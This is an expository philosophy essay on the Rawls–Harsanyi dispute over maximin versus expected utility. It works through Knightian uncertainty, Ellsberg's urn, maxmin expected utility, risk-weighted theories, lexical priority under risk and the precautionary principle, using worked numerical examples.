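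Rawls later avoids much of this criticism by dividing the case for his principles into two comparisons. In the first, the parties compare his principles as a whole with average utility as the only principle of justice. In the second, they keep his principles of liberty and opportunity and decide whether to add the difference principle or average utility with a guaranteed social minimum, which is close to Hare's proposal. The maximin argument for equal basic liberties belongs to the first comparison, where Rawls thinks it quite decisive. He defends the difference principle on other grounds, such as reciprocity.

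Rawls's main example is religious freedom. The parties do not know whether the people they represent belong to a majority religion or a minority one. A society that maximised average utility might restrict the freedoms of a small, weak minority to benefit a large majority. Rawls compares the parties to trustees. A trustee who gambled on her client belonging to the majority would show that she did not take religious conviction seriously. Hubin's remarks about pay rises have much less force here, since a believer whose freedom of worship is secure and equal to everyone else's may well feel that she would gain little from having more of it than others do.

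Rawls gives the parties a reason for caution that the passenger to Chicago does not have. Someone who takes a gamble can plan to repair the damage if it goes badly. The parties are making a permanent agreement in good faith, and those they represent must live by it and support it whatever position they end up in. The parties should therefore reject principles that some of those people could not bring themselves to honour. Because this argument is about what people can sincerely promise, it does not rely on maximin and would apply even to parties who were willing to gamble.

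Finally, Rawls no longer requires all three conditions to hold in full. It is enough for the grave-risk condition to hold fully, provided that the guaranteeable level is reasonably satisfactory and the probability condition holds at least in part. He gives the probability condition "a relatively minor role" in his argument for the basic liberties because it raises difficult questions about the theory of probability that he wants to avoid as far as possible.

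### Does maximin add anything to expected utility?

Harsanyi claims that maximin is reasonable only where it agrees, or nearly agrees, with expected utility theory. We can check this claim using the break-even probability, which is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The following figures are invented.

| Gain if there is no disaster | Loss if there is a disaster | Break-even probability |
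|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 9,999 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,999.99 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Smaller gains and graver losses both push the break-even probability of disaster towards zero. So when Rawls's small-gains and grave-risk conditions are strongly satisfied, expected utility theory favours the safe option at almost every possible probability of disaster. The chooser needs to believe only that this probability is above a very low figure, so she doesn't need an estimate of it.

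Hubin reconstructs Rawls's argument using the idea of a quasi-dominant option, one that is at least roughly as good as its rivals in every circumstance and vastly better in at least one. He replaces the dollar figures in Rawls's table of three decisions with utilities for someone who cares little about gains above $500, to show how the table could contain such an option.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
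|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Decision 3 yields at most 0.6 less utility than the alternatives in the good circumstances and at least 12 more in the bad one. If the other two circumstances keep their relative proportions, Decision 3 is best when the probability of Circumstance 1 is above about 4 per cent with Hubin's utilities, compared with about 29 per cent with the dollar figures. At the probabilities of 5, 15 and 80 per cent used earlier, the expected utilities of the three decisions are about 5.0, 5.1 and 5.3, so maximin and expected utility now both favour Decision 3.

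They would disagree again if Circumstance 1 had a probability of 1 per cent. Hubin therefore adds that choosing a quasi-dominant option is reasonable only if the circumstances in which it is much better have a non-negligible combined probability. A chooser who makes even a small sacrifice for protection against some event has to suppose that the event is not too improbable. So the argument that best supports Rawls's use of maximin still depends on an assumption about probabilities, though a weak one.

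The probability condition therefore matters only when the real risk might be below the break-even point. If the chooser is confident that the risk is higher, expected utility theory already favors playing safe. If she is confident that it is lower, as with an ordinary flight, the condition fails and Rawls does not recommend maximin. So the two sides can disagree only when she cannot tell whether the risk is above or below that point.

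Even then, quite modest doubts about an activity's safety can lead expected utility theory to the same cautious decision as maximin. Suppose the break-even probability of disaster is 1 in 10,000, and the chooser is nearly sure that the activity is perfectly safe but gives a 2 per cent chance to the possibility that its risk of disaster is 1 in 100. Her overall probability of disaster is 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000, so she should refuse. To recommend the activity, she would need to be more than 99 per cent confident that the 1 in 100 figure was wrong. Harsanyi therefore seems largely right about where the two rules agree. A follower of Rawls can welcome the agreement, because maximin would then give the right decision without the chooser having to settle on those percentages.

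Rawls came close to this position. In 2001 he wrote that the parties' use of maximin is consistent with maximising expected utility, provided that "utility" means only a ranking of options by how well they serve people's fundamental interests. To show how a utilitarian might understand his argument, he drew a utility curve that is almost flat above the level his principles guarantee and falls steeply below it. He denied that this made his theory utilitarian, since any conception of justice can be described as maximising "a suitably doctored utility function". It mattered to him that the curve's shape comes from the needs of free and equal citizens, not from people's actual preferences.

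But a steep curve does not justify refusing every risk. If the loss is finite and the gain is above zero, some probability of disaster is small enough to accept. Rawls writes that people would never put their basic liberties in jeopardy while a satisfactory alternative was available, and that some interests are not negotiable. Taken literally, this means the parties would refuse to risk their liberties even if they learned that the chance of belonging to a persecuted minority was one in a trillion. That violates continuity, just as a refusal to fly does. Harsanyi could say that the passenger who refuses to risk her life for any job, at any odds, also regards her life as non-negotiable.

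Rawls considers an opponent who thinks that all interests can be traded against one another at some rate, and he concludes that the discussion has then reached an apparent impasse. He seems right. The three conditions protect Rawls from Harsanyi's flight example, but they do not by themselves show that liberty is exempt from continuity. He needs lexical priority for that, and Arrow observes that lexical priority would not distinguish him from the utilitarians. If every individual really preferred more liberty to any amount of income, maximising the sum of satisfactions would also put liberty first.

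### Is the restricted rule trivial?

The more closely a situation fits Rawls's conditions, the less it seems to need a special rule. Suppose someone wants to reach $500 and cares nothing for money beyond that. In Rawls's original table, which is in hundreds of dollars, every entry above 5 is then worth the same to him as a 5.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
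| Decision 1 | −7 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Decision 3 now weakly dominates the other two. Harsanyi would choose it, and so would someone following almost any decision rule. The probabilities make no difference unless Circumstance 1 is impossible.

Rawls can reply that he described a chooser who cares "very little, if anything", for further gains. The rule is completely trivial, and so beyond dispute, only if the chooser cares nothing for them. If he cares a little, as in Hubin's table, he gives something up by playing safe and faces a real decision. But then the probability of disaster starts to matter again, and maximin may be wrong. The restricted rule therefore becomes useful only as it becomes open to Harsanyi's objection. There may be intermediate cases, such as the untested aircraft, in which the rule saves the chooser from a pointless attempt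 at precision.

The charge weakens maximin more than it weakens Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls needed to show that the parties in the original position have a satisfactory minimum available and that the alternatives might be intolerable. These are substantial claims about liberty and society, and he spends a large part of his book defending them. If they are true, it hardly matters whether we call the last step of his argument maximin or dominance.

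### Does maximin require infinite risk aversion?

Economists had a different complaint. Arrow described exclusive concern with the worst possible outcome as an extreme form of risk aversion, and a calculation shows how extreme. Suppose a person can have 2 units of income for certain or take a gamble that pays 100 units but has a small probability of paying only 1. Let the utility of an income *x* be −1/*x*ᵃ, where a higher value of *a* makes the person more cautious. She refuses the gamble when

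1/2ᵃ < *p* + (1 − *p*)/100ᵃ,

where *p* is the probability of getting only 1 unit. The last term is tiny, so she refuses roughly when *p* is greater than 1/2ᵃ.

| Probability of getting only 1 unit | Smallest whole number *a* at which she refuses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 30 |

Someone with *a* = 10 is very averse to risk. Offered an even chance of 1.8 units or a fortune of any size, she would rather keep her 2 units. Yet she would accept the gamble in the table if it carried a one-in-a-million chance of the bad outcome. For any finite value of *a*, she would accept if that chance were small enough. Only infinite aversion would lead her to refuse however small the chance, as maximin requires.

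Arrow had a related worry that applying maximin to Harsanyi's utilities would count risk aversion twice. The utilities Harsanyi averages come from choices among gambles, so they already reflect people's aversion to risk. Rawls largely avoids this problem because he measures outcomes in money or primary goods. Hubin notes that this point is easy to miss and makes maximin considerably more plausible.

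A defender of maximin can answer the main charge by rejecting the left-hand column of the table. Risk aversion describes how someone responds to given probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty there are no well-grounded probabilities, so a refusal does not show that *a* is infinite. A person with *a* = 10 would also refuse if she merely suspected that the danger was greater than 1 in 1,000.

Harsanyi argues that a maximin chooser behaves as if she gave the worst possibility a probability of one, or nearly one, even if she doesn't think in those terms. That is a fair description of someone who follows maximin whatever the payoffs, but it is too strong for someone who follows it only under Rawls's conditions. If a gamble offers a gain of 1 and risks a loss of 999, an expected-utility chooser would refuse it whenever the probability of the loss was above 1 in 1,000, so refusing is no evidence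 that someone considers the disaster likely.

The appeal to uncertainty protects maximin only as long as the uncertainty is nearly complete. If engineers can establish that the probability of disaster lies between one in a billion and one in a million, its exact value is still uncertain. But anyone who refuses the gamble in the table now needs a value of *a* of at least 20, even if the probability is one in a million, and the charge of extreme aversion applies again. This makes the appeal to uncertainty harder for Rawls to use after 2001, when he let the probability condition hold only in part.

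In Rawls's account, the parties are cautious because they act for others, whose basic rights are at stake and whose particular aims they do not know. He agreed that an argument based on a psychological horror of uncertainty would be very weak, and said that Arrow and Harsanyi had not been unreasonable in reading him as making one. In the revised *Theory* he had already set out to show that his principles would be rational for anyone whose aversion to uncertainty about securing their fundamental interests was within the normal range.

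Appealing to the parties' responsibilities as trustees is a better reply than appealing to missing probabilities, because it explains their caution without attributing a strange temperament to them. A trustee who refuses to risk a client's only home on a promising investment may take considerable risks with her own savings. But trustees also accept dangers to the people in their care when the probability is low enough, as guardians do when they take children on aeroplanes. A trustee's responsibilities can explain why the parties' break-even probability would be very low, but not why it would be zero.

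## Can a rational person decide without probabilities?

Rawls recommended maximin for situations in which nobody can reliably say how likely the outcomes are. Harsanyi denied that a rational person is ever in such a situation. He argued that even without statistics, she has subjective probabilities, which her choices reveal. If he is right, Rawls's probability condition never gives anyone a reason not to calculate expected utility. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* rejects views like Harsanyi's, which are common in economics, and holds that people sometimes cannot assign probabilities to outcomes they can imagine.

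### The two $100 bets

Harsanyi imagines offering someone a choice between two free bets. One pays $100 if candidate X wins the next election, and the other pays $100 if X does not win. Refusing both would be irrational, since some chance of $100 is better than none. Harsanyi infers that she gives X a probability of at least 1/2 if she takes the first bet, and at most 1/2 if she takes the second. Either choice commits her to a view about the election, even if she never thought about it in numbers.

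One choice narrows her probability only to half of the scale, but further choices can narrow it more. Suppose she prefers a bet on X to a lottery with a known 60 per cent chance of $100, but prefers a lottery with a 70 per cent chance to the bet. Her probability for X then lies between 60 and 70 per cent. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that anyone whose preferences obey certain postulates acts as if she were maximising expected utility with some set of subjective probabilities. Harsanyi quotes two of these postulates. The first is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The second is that a more valuable prize is better than a less valuable one at the same probability. He describes the rest as more technical but equally compelling.

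The inference from the bets is weaker than it looks, because someone with no idea about the election may pick one arbitrarily. If she gave X a probability of exactly 1/2, she should prefer whichever bet had its prize raised to $101. If she still has no preference, whichever bet has the extra dollar, no single probability describes her. Harsanyi could reply that she ought to have a preference, but then his argument would rest on the postulates, and the bets would only illustrate them.

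### Does a maximin chooser expect the worst?

Harsanyi uses the same reasoning to claim that a maximin chooser treats the worst possibility as nearly certain. If maximin leads her to a foolish decision, she can't excuse it by saying that she never assigned any probabilities.

This description fits the flight to Chicago only because the flight is the one risky option. A maximin chooser stays in New York, as would someone who was certain that the plane would crash. Suppose the two election bets come with a third option, a guaranteed dollar.

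| | X wins | X does not win | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet against X | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Guaranteed payment | $1 | $1 | $1 |

A maximin chooser takes the dollar. No single probability of X's winning would explain this, because at least one of the bets is always worth $50 or more on average. To reject both bets on Harsanyi's interpretation, she would have to treat X's defeat as nearly certain when she considers the first and X's victory as nearly certain when she considers the second. (An expected-utility chooser could take the dollar if it were worth at least half as much to her as $100. A maximin chooser would take a cent.)

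Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, distinguishes Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which tells people what to believe, from maximin, which is a rule for choosing actions and does not measure how likely anything is. Savage's theorem doesn't help Harsanyi either, because it supplies probabilities only for people who obey its postulates, and Harsanyi's main complaint about maximin is that it violates one of the usual requirements, continuity.

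So Harsanyi's second claim is false as a general description, but the example that refutes it also counts against maximin. The chooser could toss a coin to decide which bet to take. That would give her an even chance of $100 whatever X's prospects were, so her ignorance about the election would no longer matter. Under maximin she should still take the dollar, because she might end up with nothing if she bets.

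The description is more accurate in the original position. The worst-off position is by definition the worst one in every society, so assigning probability one to occupying it reproduces the maximin choices there. Harsanyi adds that nothing could justify such certainty. But people can give that position special weight without expecting to occupy it, just as Rawls's parties can choose as if an enemy will assign them their places without believing that one will.

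### What Rawls requires of a probability

Rawls did not reject subjective probabilities altogether. He thought that followers of Savage had a strong case for using hunches and common-sense estimates systematically instead of bringing them in afterwards to adjust a result. But he held that a probability can justify a decision only if it has an objective basis, meaning that it rests on knowledge of particular facts or on reasonable beliefs about them. The evidence must give some indication of the relative strength of the tendencies that affect the outcome, though it need not consist of observed frequencies.

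Someone choosing between the election bets can usually meet this requirement, since she knows something about the candidates. The parties in the original position can't, because the veil of ignorance hides every particular fact about their society. Their only basis for assuming an equal chance of being anyone would be the principle of insufficient reason. Rawls sees the appeal of this principle, since it covers both ignorance and evidence in one theory, and later evidence can correct the initial probabilities. But the parties' agreement is final, so any later evidence would come too late for them to use.

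Rawls therefore calls the equal chances "merely as-if probabilities". They give the parties no independent reason to choose average utility, and he thinks that appealing to them stipulates that principle indirectly. This seems right if the equal chances are read as a belief. Harsanyi also reads them as an expression of equal concern for everyone, which avoids the criticism, but only by openly making a moral assumption.

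Rawls finds in the work of the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth an argument that facts about society could make the chances objectively equal. According to this argument, if a government maximises utility on many separate occasions, each person can expect to do best in the long run because gains and losses even out. Rawls replies that this works only if each decision has small and largely independent effects, and if people move between social positions at random or something else spreads the benefits evenly. His example is a country that removes long-standing tariffs on imported food to help workers in new industries. The change may raise total utility, but it could permanently weaken the position of those who live off the land, and later decisions might not make up for it.

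Rawls also discounts the equal chances because the parties want their decision to seem responsible to the people it will affect, and we are more reluctant to take great risks for our descendants than for ourselves. He allows two exceptions. We may take such risks when we cannot avoid them, or when objective information shows the probable gains to be so large that our descendants would think it irresponsible to refuse. The second exception is a considerable concession, because it allows a large and well-supported benefit to outweigh a risk of disaster.

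Harsanyi thinks the argument from descendants is more convincing in reverse. If the original position had really happened, everyone except the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor who gave that person undue priority, for example because it deprived them of a life-saving drug or a university education. But Harsanyi assumes what he needs to show when he calls the priority "undue". A descendant born into serfdom could complain about an ancestor who gambled on average utility, and whether that complaint outweighs the others is a moral question. Peres sides with Rawls to the extent that ordinary social norms call for prudence when people decide for others.

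### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, posed a stronger challenge to Savage's postulates. In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. People choose between the top two bets in this table, then between the bottom two.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
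| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. Let *R*, *B* and *Y* be someone's probabilities for the three colours. If she bets on red because she thinks it gives her the better chance, then *R* > *B*. If she bets on black or yellow for the same reason, then *B* + *Y* > *R* + *Y*, so *B* > *R*. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. The utility of money makes no difference, because the prize is always $100.

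The two pairs of bets differ only in the yellow column, where both bets in a pair always pay the same. Under Savage's postulates, such a column should not affect the choice, just as an unrelated accident that would kill the passenger in either city should not affect her decision to fly. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes the usual choices as deliberate and orderly, and argues that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from them. When he tried such bets on leading decision theorists, some, including Savage, stood by their choices after reflection.

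Ellsberg's urn does not support maximin, because all four bets can pay nothing and a maximin chooser therefore has no preference in either pair. Ellsberg suggests that many people, without expecting the worst, act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, which is a much milder attitude than treating disaster as nearly certain.

A follower of Harsanyi can say that the usual choices are a mistake. Peres, discussing a version with two urns, suggests that people might see this if they thought of both choices as a single bet. If the same draw decides both choices in the three-colour version, someone who bets on red and then on black or yellow wins exactly $100 whatever the colour of the ball, and so does someone who makes the two opposite choices. The unknown proportion doesn't affect the combined result. Peres also cites experiments by Binmore, Stewart and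 Voorhoeve in which people minded unknown chances less when the experimenters assured them that a random process, with no human interference, would determine the outcome. Some of the aversion may therefore be a suspicion that someone has rigged the urn.

The combined bet is a good argument when people face both choices. It is weaker when they face only one, because nothing cancels the uncertainty. The passenger to Chicago can't take a second bet that would make up for her death if the plane crashed. The usual choices show that sensible people can act on something looser than a single set of probabilities, but not that they are right to do so.

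### Sets of probabilities

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed a rule that accounts for the choices in Ellsberg's urn. A person with too little information to settle on one set of probabilities works out the expected utility of each option under every set she considers possible. She then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

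If the prize has a utility of 1, the bet on red has an expected utility of 1/3, and the lowest expected utility of the bet on black is 0. In the second choice, the lowest expected utility is 1/3 for red or yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow. The rule selects red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second, as most people do.

In the flight example, death had a utility of 0, the New York job 0.999 and the Chicago job 1, so the break-even probability of a crash was 1 in 1,000. The rule now gives different answers for different ranges of risk.

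| Crash probabilities she considers possible | Lowest expected utility of flying | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 1 million | 0.999999 | Fly |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 | 0.99 | Stay |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | Stay |

In the first row, she doesn't know the crash probability to within a factor of a thousand, but she still flies because every probability she takes seriously is below the break-even point. In the last row, she rules out no probability, and the rule becomes maximin. A maximin chooser treats every probability as possible and judges each option by the one least favourable to it, so she need not think disaster likely. This describes what maximin assumes better than Harsanyi's account does.

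Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, as Savage did for expected utility, and their axioms include continuity. They weaken the axiom that would rule out Ellsberg's choices, requiring only that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed outcome does not reverse a preference between them. They also assume that someone who is indifferent between two options will consider a random mixture of them at least as good as either. This fits the election bets, where tossing a coin replaces an unknown chance of $100 with a known one.

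Harsanyi argued in 1975 that the only alternative to subjective probabilities was a rule from the maximin family, and that all such rules led to highly irrational decisions in important cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule belongs to that family, but a person who follows it can take ordinary flights, and she gives up the guaranteed dollar for a bet on the election when her uncertainty about the result is moderate. If she thinks that X's chance is between 40 and 60 per cent, and values each dollar equally, either bet is worth at least $40 to her. She would still take a guaranteed $45 over either bet. No single probability would justify that choice, but it is cautious and hardly absurd.

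The rule ignores how plausible each probability in the set is, a weakness that Harsanyi would recognise. Suppose that the passenger gives a chance of only 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the risk of a crash is 1 in 100, and otherwise considers the flight practically safe. Her overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, well below her break-even point. But if 1 in 100 is in her set at all, the rule requires her to stay at home. To avoid this, she has to leave out hypotheses that are too improbable to matter, which requires a judgement about probabilities.

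One way to soften the rule is to give some weight to the highest expected utility as well as the lowest. The philosopher Lara Buchak describes this version, known as α-maximin, in her work on charitable giving. For a risk between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100, as in the second row of the table, the passenger would fly only if she gave slightly more than 90 per cent of the weight to the highest expected utility, so a moderate softening would not change her decision.

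### Unknown probabilities and bad outcomes

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), also by Buchak, distinguishes two reasons why someone might pay special attention to the worst case. One is ambiguity-aversion, which means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when one cannot give precise probabilities. The other is risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), Buchak calls the two attitudes conceptually independent, so a person can have either, both or neither.

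In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. In expected utility theory, the weight is the probability of getting at least that much. A risk-avoidant person uses a smaller weight, such as the square of that probability. In the flight example, the worst outcome is 0 and the improvement is 1, with a probability of 1 − *p*. Flying is then worth (1 − *p*)² to her, which is more than 0.999 when *p* is below about 1 in 2,000. Her break-even probability is about half what it would be under expected utility theory, but she still takes any ordinary flight.

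The extra weight goes to each option's worst outcome, so it can fall on X's defeat for one election bet and on X's victory for the other. Maximin is the extreme case, which gives no weight to improvements that are not certain. Buchak discusses a person who always stays at home because driving might lead to an accident. She considers this person coherent but unreasonable, like someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a scratched finger. If she is right, Harsanyi's examples show that maximin is an unreasonable attitude to ordinary risks, but not that its followers are inconsistent.

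Rawls's probability condition matters to a defence of maximin based on ambiguity-aversion, but not to one based on risk-avoidance. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* argues that risk-avoidance is the better basis for the difference principle because it picks out the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters. Suppose researchers discovered that a certain set of institutions always puts 60 per cent of people in the upper class and 20 per cent in each of two lower classes. If the case for favouring the worst-off depended only on unknown probabilities, this discovery would undermine it. But few people who care about the worst-off would expect such a statistic to change their minds.

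Buchak's conclusion about justice lies between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, giving more weight to the interests of people who are worse off but some weight to everyone's. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that the parties' attitude to ambiguity matters too, since parties averse to it would support a version of egalitarianism with a quite different logical form.

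### Equal chances and class sizes

Buchak reaches this conclusion by adopting Harsanyi's assumption that the parties have an equal chance of being each person. Weithman (2025) argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that this assumption requires far too much information for Rawls's question of how a society's basic institutions should distribute primary goods. Everyone in the same class has roughly the same goods, and a party's chance of being in a class equals that class's share of the population, so the parties would have to know those shares for every principle they consider.

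Weithman doubts that anyone could know the class sizes. The classes that would result from maximising average utility depend on the wages needed to fill each necessary job. Those wages depend on how much individuals value leisure, whom they have to support and how much they envy one another. Labour markets may also settle at different points in different societies. He offers this as a conjecture he cannot prove. It gives a reason to doubt that anyone could know exact class sizes, but perhaps not rough ranges, and a rule like Gilboa and Schmeidler's can work with ranges.

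Buchak had anticipated the objection. She argued that if we could know the class sizes, there would be no reason to hide them from the parties, because knowing them would not tempt the parties to favour themselves. Weithman agrees that the knowledge would not make them partial, but he would still exclude it for the sake of autonomy. He thinks the parties should choose as free and equal persons, not as members of a society with a particular economy and culture. If they rejected average utility because of the class sizes it would produce in one society, their principles would presuppose that society's features, and nobody could use those principles to judge whether the features were just.

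This is a serious argument about first principles of justice, but it does not support ignoring evidence on other questions. Weithman himself accepts that Buchak's approach may suit questions such as how to distribute scarce medical resources or the costs of climate policy, where information about a particular society is almost certainly necessary.

Rawls therefore built the parties' ignorance into the original position for moral reasons. In *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute* (2018), the philosopher Michael Moehler argues more broadly that the two men reached different conclusions about justice because they were trying to model different moral ideals. Harsanyi's equal chances give everyone's interests the same weight, and Rawls's veil keeps the principles independent of social accident. Many commentators instead treat the dispute as one about the correct use of decision theory in the original position,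 and agree with Harsanyi. We can use decision theory to work out the consequences of either model, but not to determine which ideal is right.

Moehler's diagnosis is convincing for the original position, but it doesn't apply to the flight. No ideal of impartiality or autonomy requires the passenger to disregard the crash statistics she has.

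## Do other decision rules also give way to tiny probabilities of disaster?

Harsanyi's continuity argument counts against maximin because a maximin chooser would refuse to fly however small the probability of a crash. Rules that take account of probabilities can also have this fault. Even under expected utility theory, which satisfies continuity, a tiny probability can decide a choice if the possible loss is large enough.

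### Minimising the probability of death

A rule that gives survival lexical priority over work selects the option with the lowest probability of death, and job quality matters only when those probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose the New Yorker has three job offers and, more realistically than in Harsanyi's example, could also die if she stays at home.

| Option | Probability of death | Utility of the job | Expected utility |
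|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in New York | 2 in 10 million | 0.999 | 0.9989998 |
| Fly to Boston | 1 in 10 million | 0.999 | 0.9989999 |
| Fly to Chicago | 3 in 10 million | 1 | 0.9999997 |

Maximin cannot rank these options, because the worst outcome of each is death. The lexical rule ranks Boston first and Chicago last, so she flies to Boston for a job as tedious as the one in New York. Under this rule, she would turn down the Chicago job however good it was. Expected utility theory ranks Chicago first, and would still rank it above New York if the flight to Chicago were thousands of times more dangerous.

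The lexical rule violates continuity at the point where the two options carry equal risk, rather than at zero risk as maximin does. If the Chicago flight gradually became safer, she would keep preferring New York until the two risks were equal, and then change her mind all at once.

Exact ties are also very rare, so the lower value, which matters only in a tie, would hardly ever count in practice. Two offices on the same street differ in their wiring, their stairs and the traffic outside, so one of them is almost certainly a little safer. The rule then ignores salary, interest and everything else about the jobs.

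The break-even formula shows how such a rule relates to expected utility theory. The break-even probability approaches zero as the loss grows, and an infinite loss would make it exactly zero.

Assigning death a utility of minus infinity does not produce the lexical rule, however. In Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority*, a doctor must choose between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.000001 per cent. If death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor may give any of them. The three job offers would be ranked equal for the same reason.

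Lexicographic utilities avoid this result. Each outcome gets a pair of numbers, such as (−1, 0) for a death and (0, −1) for a headache. The chooser compares options by the expected value of the first number and uses the second only to break ties. The doctor must then give the safest drug. This theory satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility except continuity. But it also forbids a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend, because any chance of a fatal accident outweighs any number of headaches.

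### Absolute duties under risk

Some moral theories contain absolute duties, which no amount of good can override. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how such a theory should treat an action that might break one of these duties. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The rescuers don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, they need to know how sure of his guilt they must be before they may shoot.

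In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the problem to every theory that ranks one consideration lexically above another. His main example is the duty not to punish the innocent. If a court must refuse to convict whenever there is any chance of innocence, it can never convict anyone. If the duty applies only when innocence is certain, it almost never applies.

That leaves a threshold, such as a maximum acceptable probability of innocence. Huemer objects that two actions can each fall below the threshold but together exceed it. Suppose the New Yorker refuses any risk of death above 1.5 in 10 million and is considering two separate trips, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million. Each trip is acceptable whether or not she takes the other, but taking both is not.

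One could reply that risks add up, so she should count the total. Huemer answers that counting the total across all the actions a policy covers would rule out almost any criminal justice system. Suppose the threshold for the risk of punishing an innocent person is 1 per cent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 100,000. After a million convictions at that level, the chance that at least one of those convicted is innocent is above 99.99 per cent, well above the threshold. If each juror counted only their own past verdicts, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury.

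Another reply applies the threshold to each potential victim separately. This would allow the courts to operate, because each innocent person runs only a small risk. But Huemer imagines a soldier who could end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. The soldier could also end the war by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, which would kill a million innocent people. A threshold of 10 per cent per person would forbid shooting the brother but allow destroying a city, because each resident's risk does not exceed 10 per cent.

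Huemer himself proposes giving the duty a large but finite weight *W*. An action with a probability *p* of breaking the duty then has a reason of weight *p* × *W* against it. Some defenders of absolute duties would find this too weak, since a large enough benefit could justify punishing someone known to be innocent. But the proposal treats risk the same way as expected utility theory and has none of the other answers' defects in that respect.

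Harsanyi had already criticised Rawls's lexical priority of liberty on grounds that do not involve risk. He thought that economic growth in a poor country might require some limits on civil liberties, and he objected to philosophers telling such countries that no amount of development could justify them. Someone could reject this argument and still accept Huemer's, because a person who would not trade freedom of speech for any amount of growth might well accept a one-in-a-billion risk to it for a large benefit.

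### Lexical utilities as a practical rule

The most developed recent defence of a lexical rule comes from work on the precautionary principle, the idea that serious threats warrant action before the science is certain. Critics say a government cannot use the principle to decide how to divide its resources among several possible catastrophes. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, answer with lexical utilities, which give each outcome two numbers. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the second covers ordinary costs and benefits.

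If several equally bad catastrophes are possible, the rule is to minimise the expected number of them. Suppose a budget could cut one risk from 3 to 2 in 1,000 or another from 10 to 8 in 1,000. Under this rule, the government should spend it on the second risk, because that prevents twice as many expected catastrophes. This gives the critics a clear answer, which maximin could not do. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2025), in *Reasonable Precaution or Unjust Discrimination?*, apply a lexical model to moral choices and note that it includes expected utility theory as a special case. When no outcome counts as a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is always 0, so only ordinary costs and benefits matter.

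Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, tests the model on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Before its first run in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed attempts to stop the project. Stefánsson has no doubt that the experiment was justifiable, but he thinks no one could be absolutely certain that the critics were wrong. The lexical rule would therefore have required CERN to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits. This holds even if humanity might die out anyway, because the rule favours whichever option has the lower probability of extinction.

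A natural fix is to treat any risk below some threshold as negligible and ignore it. But if CERN's estimate were just under the threshold, one more dissenting professor could push it over, and the experiment would go from acceptable to forbidden, however large its benefits. Making the threshold vague leads to a different problem. Stefánsson imagines that God offers a government a series of increases in national income, each with a minute additional chance of human extinction. If no single step matters, the government accepts them all. By the end the total risk is plainly not negligible, and under the rule the government should have kept what it had at the start. The government's choices therefore form a cycle, unless at some step the rule permits neither accepting nor refusing.

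Whether a risk is negligible can also depend on how someone describes it. Martin Smith imagines ten million identical pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. If risks below 1 in 5 million are negligible, it is permissible to give a friend one of the pills for a headache. But the chance of picking any particular pill is also 1 in 10 million, so if each pill counts as a separate outcome, every outcome is negligible and there is nothing left to evaluate. Smith therefore defines negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. Stefánsson thinks this definition is still precise enough to make a trivial difference decisive.

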